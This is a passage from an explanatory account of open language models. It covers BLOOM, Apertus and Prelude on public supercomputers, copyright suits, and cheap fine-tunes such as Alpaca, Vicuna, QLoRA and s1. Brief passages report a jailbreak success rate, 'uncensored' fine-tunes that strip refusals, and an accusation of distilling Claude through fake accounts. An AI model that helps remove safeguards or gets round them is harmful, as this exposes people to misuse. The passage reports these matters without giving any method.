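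The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability in London but dropped its claim about training during the trial, because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's claim about the weights, ruling that a model which does not store or reproduce the photographs is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that had reproduced its watermark. In December the court gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on the weights. Getty has also sued in California.

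Three American artists, led by the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability and other companies in US federal court in January 2023. The judge dismissed most of the first complaint but let the main copyright claims in a revised version proceed in August 2024, citing Mostaque's boast that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file. The court has set the trial for April 2027, so the central question in the American case, whether training on the pictures was fair use, will probably stay open until then.

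LAION has fared better in Germany, where the photographer Robert Kneschke sued it for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption. A Hamburg court found in 2024 that a legal exception for scientific research covered the download, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025. The rulings protect a non-profit building a dataset, but the courts did not decide what a company may do with that dataset afterwards.

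## Models from public supercomputers: BLOOM, Apertus and Prelude

The academics behind Stable Diffusion got their GPUs from a start-up that wanted a product in return. Governments also own large GPU clusters, which they lend to researchers for free, usually without asking for control over the results. European groups have used these clusters to train language models from scratch, including BLOOM in France (2022), Apertus in Switzerland (2025) and Prelude in Italy (2026).

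### Getting hours on a shared machine

To get time on a public supercomputer, researchers write a proposal that explains the science, asks for a number of machine-hours and shows that their code runs efficiently. Staff at the computing centre check the technical part, and outside experts judge the rest. Successful applicants pay nothing and receive a fixed number of hours, which they usually must use within about a year. AI researchers compete for these hours with climate scientists, chemists and physicists.

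In the European Union, much of this time comes through EuroHPC, which the EU runs jointly with member countries. In May 2025 it granted 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, to generate artificial training text in European languages, according to OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025). OpenEuroLLM is the EU-funded consortium that later built Prelude.

A grant of hours does not normally reserve particular GPUs. A user submits a job, stating how many GPUs it needs and for how long. Scheduling software starts the job when enough GPUs are free and stops it at a time limit, often about a day. This works well for a simulation that finishes overnight, but training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs for months, and after each stop the job may have to wait in the queue again. The centre also shuts the machine down for maintenance and updates its software for everyone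 at once, which can break working code.

The fixed total of hours is also a problem, because a group may not get back the hours used by a failed run. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes a language-model project that had nearly used up its hours on Leonardo and planned to continue on MareNostrum, in Barcelona. The move gave the project newer chips, but changing machines also means copying the data and getting the code to run well on the new one.

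### BLOOM: a thousand volunteers and a French grant

BLOOM began when GENCI, the French agency that buys national supercomputers, granted computing time on Jean Zay, a machine near Paris. Hugging Face and language researchers from France then organized a year-long workshop, BigScience, to use it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and that hundreds contributed directly. They included Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2 at Brown, and EleutherAI members such as Stella Biderman.

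The volunteers split into 30 working groups on subjects from data to law. They assembled 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages made up 82% of the text, while the whole Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, accounted for 0.4 gigabytes.

Early trials with a 104-billion-parameter model on older V100 GPUs failed beyond recovery. The team suspected the chips' number format, which cannot represent very large values. Jean Zay's newer A100s supported a format with a much wider range, and the problem disappeared when the team used it.

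BigScience trained the final model, with 176 billion parameters, on 48 servers with eight A100s each. It kept four more servers in reserve, which took over automatically when a GPU failed, and the program saved a checkpoint every three hours. The worst interruptions, caused by a software bug and full disks, lasted 5 to 10 hours. Training took about three and a half months and 1.08 million GPU-hours. BigScience valued its grant at about €3 million. Renting GPUs for the final run alone, at $2 to $3 an hour each, would have cost $2.2–3.2 million.

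BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. Anyone can download it for free, but its licence forbids 13 kinds of harmful use. The code has an ordinary open-source licence without those restrictions.

#### Scores against models of GPT-3's generation

BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3, and by the usual rule it used about a quarter more training compute:

6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

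On HELM, a Stanford set of English tests, BLOOM was roughly level with the original GPT-3. It scored below OPT, Meta's model of the same size, and the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Le Scao and colleagues also compared BLOOM with OPT on a set of English comprehension tasks. Given one worked example, BLOOM matched or beat OPT on all of them, but both models scored close to chance on most.

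BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt. GPT-NeoX-20B, with a ninth of the parameters, solved 15.4%. When both were allowed 100 attempts at each problem, BLOOM solved 55% and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 41%.

BLOOM translated well between widely spoken languages, and from Swahili into English it beat a small model built specifically for translation. Its translations between Swahili and Yoruba were close to useless, scoring about 1 out of 100. The training data included both languages, but too little of either to help much.

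#### Why BLOOM had less use than its size suggested

BLOOM was expensive to run. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take 352 gigabytes, which nearly fills five 80-gigabyte GPUs. BigScience's online service used 16 GPUs, which would cost about $770 a day at $2 an hour each. GPT-J ran on one good gaming card. BigScience also published five smaller versions of BLOOM, but the largest, with 7.1 billion parameters, was not clearly better than GPT-J at programming. It solved fewer problems on the first attempt (7.7% against 11.6%) and slightly more when allowed 100 attempts.

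BLOOM was also far too large for the amount of text it was trained on, which was about 2 tokens per parameter. During the training, DeepMind published its finding that about 20 tokens per parameter works best. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which was all it could do so late. By DeepMind's ratio, BigScience should have used the same compute to train a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better and would have cost a third as much to run, but BigScience would have needed over three times as much text as it had collected.

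BLOOM was a base model, which BigScience fine-tuned on prompts from 83 datasets to make BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ followed instructions much better, but most of those prompts were short academic exercises, and people began to expect conversation after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA to researchers, and its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests.

BLOOM remained valuable as a record of how to build such a model, because Le Scao and colleagues published their experiments, along with an account of every problem in the training run and an estimate of its emissions. Training BLOOM used a third more electricity than training OPT but emitted about a third as much carbon dioxide (25 tonnes against 70), because most French electricity is nuclear.

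### Apertus: a national machine and strict data rules

Switzerland's two federal universities of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both are fully open and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40 times as much text as BLOOM. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the 70-billion-parameter version as the first fully open model trained at this scale.

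#### Adapting Alps to a run of several months

The larger model trained on 2,048 to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs in Alps, the centre's main supercomputer, so at its peak one project occupied 38% of the machine. CSCS, which had awarded the grant, changed its normal rules to make this possible. Engineers set aside servers for large jobs, with spares in case of failure, and raised the time limit to 48 hours. They could also delay software updates on these servers while updating the ones other scientists used.

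The run still had to stop and restart because of the limit. Once each job was running properly, it queued the next one. A few minutes before time ran out, the scheduler sent a warning, and the training program saved a checkpoint and shut down. Hardware failed every few hours, so the team also saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. They chose the interval with a standard formula that balances the time spent saving against the work lost in a crash.

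Some faults took longer to find. On Alps, the processor and GPU can use each other's memory, and the operating system sometimes filled GPU memory that the training program needed. The centre also worked around faults in the GPU driver and the Linux kernel that slowed or crashed servers.

The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting start-up time and failures. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $12 million. At the best speed the team measured, 4,096 GPUs could process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that 90 days is more realistic, even with everything already set up.

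The deadline may have affected the model as well. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which normally brings a quick improvement. The 8-billion-parameter version improved as expected, but Apertus 70B hardly did. The team's main explanation is that the larger model's learning rate had been too low before the reduction, and that the model was still adapting to the latest mix of data. Because of the tight schedule, they had not worked out the right learning rate for a model this large.

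#### What the developers left out of the data

Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated programs which pages they may collect. Developers who respect it usually check the file as it was on the day of collection. The Apertus team applied the files of January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, so old pages were also excluded if their owner had since objected to AI training. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team treated sites with no such file as available, so owners could opt out but were not asked for permission.

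The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. They did this before training because anyone can fine-tune away the safe behaviour of an open-weight model. For the same reason, they didn't try to make the model resist prompts designed to get around its refusals, and left that to whoever deploys it. In a standard test, 32% of attempts to get harmful answers from Apertus 70B succeeded, compared with 22.5% for OLMo 2 32B, a fully open American model.

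The team used Goldfish loss to stop the model from memorizing text. Training normally corrects the model's prediction of every token, but Goldfish loss skips some of them. The model never learns those parts of a passage, so its output diverges from the original if it starts to reproduce the passage. A fixed calculation on the previous 50 tokens determines which tokens to skip, so repeated copies of a passage have the same gaps.

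The team tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times. Apertus generally reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. The exceptions were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these with different line breaks, which changed the choice of hidden words, so Apertus could learn from one copy the words hidden in another. The same weakness could affect a popular modern text that many sites have copied with small changes.

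#### Results

| Base model | Language understanding (average of six tests) | MMLU (general knowledge) | INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. It had the best INCLUDE score of any fully open model tested, but the company models of its size scored well above it. Its clearest success was in Romansh, a Swiss national language with few speakers. Apertus translated between German and all six written forms of Romansh better than Llama 3.3 70B did.

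Apertus's knowledge scores were disappointing for the compute it used. OLMo 2 32B beat it on MMLU with less than half the parameters and roughly a fifth of the compute. MMLU is in English, which favours OLMo, but the size of the gap suggests that experience and well-chosen data can matter as much as a large machine. The fine-tuned version of Apertus was also weak at mathematics and programming, partly because the team had not yet used the reinforcement learning that most of its rivals had. The difference in scores between the two sizes of Apertus was smaller than in most other model families.

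### Prelude: a first model from OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, brings together universities, computing centres and companies. Its budget is about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million), mostly from public subsidies, according to Sedlák in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Prelude 9B*).

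Prelude has 9.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 A100 GPUs on Leonardo. Its design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the consortium trained its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to suit European languages. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports 35 languages in the training data, while the consortium's project page reports 36, including every official EU language. About 80% of the data is English, mathematics and code, and the other languages make up the rest.

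| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | Jean Zay, France | Alps, Switzerland | Leonardo, Italy |
| GPUs | 384 | 2,048–4,096 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 2 | 214 | 1,100 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²³ |

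Prelude took 40% more compute to train than BLOOM, though it is about a twentieth of the size. DeepMind's ratio of training data to model size doesn't include the cost of running a model after training, so developers who want many people to use a model train a smaller one for longer. Prelude's weights take up 18 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

At 40% of their peak speed, 1,024 A100s could do this training in about 50 days. OpenEuroLLM published checkpoints during the run, each with sample completions in all 36 target languages, so that other researchers could study how the model was learning.

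The consortium released the final weights, intermediate checkpoints, code, settings, training logs and test results under a licence that allows any use. It also released the data for the main part of training, but has yet to release the data for the last phase, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. It expects to release an instruction-following version within weeks. For now Prelude is a base model that cannot hold a conversation and does not refuse harmful requests. OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude is among the strongest of the open models it tested on multilingual tasks, and broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size.

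The next model will have 32 billion parameters and is at an early stage, according to the project page. It can draw on a much larger grant. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that EuroHPC had awarded the project over 10 million GPU-hours on four machines: Leonardo, MareNostrum 5, LUMI in Finland and Jupiter in Germany. No AI project had received this kind of long-term access across several centres before. Spreading work over the four machines adds complications because LUMI uses AMD GPUs and the others use Nvidia GPUs. The consortium keeps shared copies of its training datasets on several of the machines so that partners do not each have to prepare and store their own (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

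Another European consortium, which includes the University of Edinburgh, trained the fully open EuroLLM-22B from scratch on MareNostrum 5, according to the university's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. It worked with Prelude's consortium on the artificial training text, but the two have built separate models for much the same languages.

### The United States: many smaller grants

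The main American programme for sharing AI computing with academics is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. A federal task force proposed it in 2023 at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using time on existing public machines and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By September 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams. That month NSF invited bids to set up a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. The money would cover running the programme, but not a large new supercomputer. Members of Congress introduced a bill to make NAIRR permanent in law in 2023 and again in 2025.

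NSF usually describes the pilot's reach in teams rather than GPU-hours, which makes it hard to compare with EuroHPC's grants. Dividing computing time among many projects limits the size of the model each can train. If 400 teams shared the 6 million GPU-hours that Apertus used, each would get 15,000. On H100s, that is enough to train a model like GPT-J with some hours to spare, or to fine-tune and study many existing models, but not to train anything close to Apertus.

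The United States also makes larger grants outside NAIRR. The Department of Energy holds a yearly competition for time on its biggest machines, including Frontier, which supplied the Olmo 3 team's 4.9 million GPU-hours. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia agreed to give the Allen Institute $152 million in money and hardware for its open models. These are separate awards rather than parts of a shared programme like EuroHPC.

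### What public compute buys

Le Scao and colleagues argued that when only companies can afford to train large models, most researchers have no part in decisions such as which languages to include. Public compute lets people outside those companies make some of these decisions. The Apertus team could give up 8% of its English text to respect website owners' wishes, and could put effort into Romansh, which has little commercial value.

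OpenEuroLLM also argues that open models give governments and firms independence, because they can adapt the models to their needs and stay in control of them. This is true of any open-weight model with a permissive licence, including many of Qwen's. The argument for full openness is stronger. Cornelißen points out that companies that have to check where a model's data came from can do so with Prelude, whereas most open models come without their data.

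Critics reply that public money is buying models well behind the frontier, and the figures support them. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, nearly six times as much as was used for Apertus 70B a year later and about 70 times as much as for Prelude. Even if OpenEuroLLM used all 10 million of its GPU-hours on one run, at the speed of a well-used H100, it would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many of those hours are on slower chips, and experiments will take up much of the time. An office that only wants a capable assistant would do better with a company's open-weight model.

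The models are also only partly independent. All three were trained on Nvidia GPUs, Prelude uses Alibaba's design, and the Apertus team used a Qwen model to judge answers when fine-tuning Apertus. These choices saved time and probably improved the results, but they make it harder to present the models as a replacement for foreign technology.

Being behind the frontier matters less for research. A scientist who wants to know how a model picks up a rare language needs its training data and checkpoints, and Qwen's developers do not release the training data. But a run that takes over a third of a national supercomputer displaces work in other sciences. That is easier to justify for a model that many groups will study than for one meant mainly to compete with better-funded companies.

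## Alpaca and the cheap adaptation of company models

Pretraining the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours. In March 2023, five doctoral students and three professors at Stanford trained Alpaca, a model that followed written instructions, in 24 GPU-hours. They needed so few because they only fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model that Meta had already pretrained. Other students and hobbyists soon fine-tuned company models too, and researchers began to argue about how much cheap fine-tuning adds.

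### LLaMA's leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLaMA* that they trained small models for unusually long to make them cheap to run. Meta trained the smallest on 1 trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter. By the usual rule, that takes 4 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model three times the size. Meta also drew on the work of EleutherAI's volunteers. It trained LLaMA partly on the Pile's Books3 collection and used rotary embeddings, citing EleutherAI.

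Meta gave the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week after the announcement, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, a user called "llamanon" posted a download link on 4chan, in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's code page to "save bandwidth".

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the leak and seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment (U.S. Senate, 2023). They complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT refused. LLaMA was a base model, so it had not been trained to refuse requests. The senators accepted that open access helps outside researchers find and fix weaknesses, but pointed out that Meta could no longer update or control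 the copies.

### Alpaca for under $600

To turn LLaMA into an assistant, the Stanford group needed thousands of instructions with good answers, which are expensive to commission from people. They generated them with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, showed the OpenAI model samples of these, and asked it for more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500.

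The Stanford researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the examples for three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to pretrain the same model, about 3,400 times as many as the fine-tuning took. At the hourly price Stanford paid, the pretraining would have cost up to about $340,000.

The five students compared Alpaca's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised them, but they were judging their own model and used single requests, such as writing an email. They noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

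Stanford put a demo online on 13 March and took it down on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Taori and colleagues said the demo had mostly served its purpose of showing people the research. They had filtered its output and added a hidden statistical watermark, but acknowledged that people who trained their own versions could avoid both.

The Stanford team published Alpaca's training data and code straight away and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights. It later released only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which is useless without a copy of LLaMA. Alpaca was limited to non-commercial research because of Meta's licence and because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the team's professors, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*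 (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance probably came from LLaMA.

### Vicuna and GPT-4 as a judge

Vicuna followed on 30 March, from students and professors at Berkeley and four other universities. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on the website ShareGPT. These conversations had several turns and longer answers than Alpaca's examples, and cost the team nothing to generate. Training took a day on eight A100s. The team rented spare cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any time, which cut the price from about $1,000 to $300.

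LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) also introduced a cheap way to compare chatbots. The team used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to help write 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 then read two chatbots' answers to each question and scored each answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, so the team advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality" and used the asterisk to add that the test was "fun and non-scientific".

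The percentage overstates how close the models were. GPT-4 gave the original LLaMA 74% of Vicuna's score, even though LLaMA often ignored instructions. The team also found that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code. Another group later showed that changing the order of the answers could change which one GPT-4 preferred. In May 2023 the Vicuna team launched Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It became one of the most widely used rankings of language models.

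### Fitting a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU

Alpaca and Vicuna each needed eight data-centre GPUs because full fine-tuning requires nearly as much memory per parameter as pretraining. Low-rank adaptation, which Stable Diffusion's users adopted for drawing styles, reduces the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training only small added tables, called adapters. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports that this cuts the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but memory use by only a factor of three, because the GPUs still have to hold the frozen model.

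*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) also compressed the frozen model. Full fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or 12 bytes per parameter. (The 16 bytes in the first section include a second, more precise copy of each weight.) With ordinary adapters, the frozen weights alone take 130 gigabytes, at 2 bytes each. QLoRA stores each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte.

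Four bits can represent only 16 values. QLoRA divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest weight, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. The levels are closer together near zero because most weights are there. QLoRA also stores each block's scaling factor in compressed form, and it converts weights back to 16 bits when a calculation needs them. The gaps between levels are too large for the tiny corrections made in training, so QLoRA applies those corrections only to the adapters, which it keeps in 16 bits.

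With the settings that Dettmers and colleagues used, the adapters for the 65-billion-parameter model contain about 0.8 billion numbers. The memory needed is then roughly:

| | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 65 billion × 0.5 bytes | 32.5 GB |
| Scaling factors | 65 billion × 0.127 bits | 1.0 GB |
| Adapters and their training records | 0.8 billion × 12 bytes | 9.6 GB |
| Total | | 43.1 GB |

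This leaves about 5 gigabytes of a 48-gigabyte GPU for intermediate results. If a long text needs more, the program temporarily moves some of the training records to the computer's main memory. *ModuLoRA* (2023) measured 36.7 gigabytes for QLoRA on short texts, and reduced this to 21.8 gigabytes for the same model, small enough for a gaming card, by storing weights in 2 bits.

In Dettmers and colleagues' tests, the compressed models performed as well after fine-tuning as uncompressed ones. They made the comparison with full fine-tuning only on smaller models, because fully fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model would have taken the hardware they were trying to avoid. QLoRA is still useful on newer models. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is too big for a 24-gigabyte gaming card at 16 bits, but can be fine-tuned in about 12 gigabytes with QLoRA.

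Dettmers and colleagues also trained a chatbot, Guanaco, in 24 hours on one GPU. It scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total on Vicuna's questions, though they warned that such tests did not reliably measure a chatbot's ability. They trained Guanaco on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers for OpenAssistant, a project organized by LAION, and it did better as a chatbot than a version trained on 450,000 examples from standard academic tasks. A small group with well-chosen examples and a strong base model could therefore make a good assistant without copying a company's model.

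### What hobbyists added

Hobbyists had begun compressing LLaMA before QLoRA came out, to run it rather than train it. Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote llama.cpp, which runs 4-bit models on ordinary computers without a GPU. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records the progress over a few days in March 2023. One user ran the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, at 10 seconds per token. Another ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later someone reached one token per second on an older phone. Volunteers then began converting each new model within days of its release. One of them, Tom Jobbins, known online as TheBloke, uploaded thousands of compressed versions.

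Other hobbyists combined models without any training. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model usually differ from it only slightly, so their changes can often be added together:

merged weights = base + a × (model 1 − base) + b × (model 2 − base)

The person merging them chooses a and b, tries the result and adjusts. This takes minutes on a home computer. A merge might combine one model's skill at following instructions with another's prose style, but the changes can conflict and make both worse. MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter merge by a hobbyist called Gryphe, became popular for role-play. Others stacked layers from two models to make a larger one. Goliath, for example, has about 120 billion parameters and was made from two 70-billion-parameter models.

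Role-play was a large part of this activity. Users wanted characters that stayed consistent over long conversations, and many disliked company chatbots that interrupted a story to refuse or lecture. Some developers published "uncensored" versions, which answer requests that the originals refuse. Fine-tuning can remove safety training because both work by changing the weights. Researchers have found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. Uncensored models are useful to novelists and people with legitimate medical or legal questions, but fraudsters can use them too.

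By late 2023, people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from others among 1.86 million on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, as developers compressed or fine-tuned one another's versions. Later generations tended to have less documentation and support fewer languages, often only English. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes the people who compress and adapt models as a new layer between the original developers and the users, and finds that their versions account for a substantial share of all downloads.

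### Does imitation close the gap?

Vicuna's 90% figure encouraged the belief that anyone could cheaply copy the best models. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open developers. If the engineer was right, customers who bought access to a company's model could use that access to copy it.

Some of the Berkeley researchers who had built Koala, a similar chatbot, tested the idea that month in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from ShareGPT and other public sources. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, and judged the best imitation model's answers at least as good about 70% of the time.

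But on standard tests, fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations did not improve the models' knowledge, programming or problem-solving, however much data the team used, and sometimes lowered their scores. Starting from a larger base model did help. The team also made a narrower dataset of 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, and tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, of which ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

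| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

The raters had responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The imitation's tone was also as confident as ChatGPT's. In one example, its explanation of a machine-learning method had the same well-organized form as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong, and a rater without expert knowledge would easily miss the error.

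Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use them. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. But they found that imitation works well for a single narrow task, as the last row of the table shows, and that imitation models pick up some of ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic language. They tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters and one simple method of imitating ChatGPT, so their results did not rule out better imitations built on stronger base models.

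### Reasoning models for less than $500

Such bases existed by early 2025. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as the largest LLaMA. Two university projects fine-tuned its instruction-following version into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers.

Berkeley's NovaSky team released Sky-T1 in January 2025. They made it by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 17,000 worked solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems, written by QwQ, a reasoning model that Alibaba had also published. Sky-T1 scored 43% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 17% for the original Qwen model and 40% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The same approach improved smaller Qwen models only modestly.

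Weeks later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere, including Hashimoto, published s1. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each, and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen's AIME score from 27% to 50%. They then added a simple trick: when the model tried to stop early, the program inserted the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. This raised the score to 57%, or 17 of the 30 problems. (The two teams' scores for the original Qwen, 17% and 27%, are three problems apart, so small differences on this test mean little.)

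| | Base model | Examples | GPU-hours of fine-tuning | Advertised cost | GPU-hours of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 | 24 | under $600 | 82,432 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | 70,000 | about 190 | $300 | 135,168 |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 152 | $450 | about 2.4 million |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 7 | under $50 | about 2.4 million |

The Qwen figure is an estimate from the usual rule, at the H100 speed assumed in the first section, and comes to about $7 million at $3 an hour. The advertised costs also leave out the development of the models that wrote the examples, the researchers' pay and most of the experiments. The s1 team also tried fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the final run. Before the "Wait" trick was applied, the resulting model solved just one more AIME problem than the version trained on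 1,000 examples. The team suspected that Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining and that a few examples were enough to bring out this ability.

Later experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers, supported this suspicion. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 with correct rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 29 percentage points. With random rewards, the score still rose by 21 points. The random rewards carried no information about mathematics, so they must have made the model use something it already had. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama or the fully open OLMo.

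Some of Qwen's existing ability may have come from memorizing the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) reports that when the same Qwen model was given the first 60% of each question, it completed 55% of the questions word for word, compared with 4% for Llama. Qwen could not do this with problems published after its release.

With a strong base model and far more data than the students used, imitation can close most of the gap with the original model in at least one kind of task. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning model, R1. The resulting model scored 73% on AIME, compared with 80% for R1 and 47% for a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting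 more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fake accounts. If the accusation is right, well-funded developers still consider imitation worth a great deal of effort, at about 300 times the scale of Alpaca.

### Depending on a company's base model

A fine-tuner must accept the terms of the base model's licence. Meta allowed most commercial use from Llama 2 onwards, but required very large companies to ask for permission and at first banned using the model's output to improve other language models. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under a licence that permits almost any use, though it kept restrictions on some sizes. Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models tend to carry more permissive licences than the models they were built from, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. A business that relies on the adapted model's licence could be breaking the original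 one without knowing it.

Undisclosed training data is a greater problem for researchers. To measure what fine-tuning adds to Qwen, they have to work out, as Wu and colleagues did, whether its training data included the test questions. Longpre and colleagues report that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Imitating another model adds a second undisclosed source, because that model's developer does not publish its training data either.

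Fine-tuners also depend on companies to keep publishing. An old base model falls behind newer ones, and no student group could afford to pretrain a replacement for Qwen2.5-32B. So far, fine-tuners have been able to switch to another company's models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked new adaptations of leading open language models on Hugging Face. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% to 69% in just over two years. Switching was easy because the same fine-tuning tools work on both, but it left more than two-thirds of new adaptations dependent on one company's release decisions.

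## Models led by single developers: Leela Zero, RWKV and nanochat

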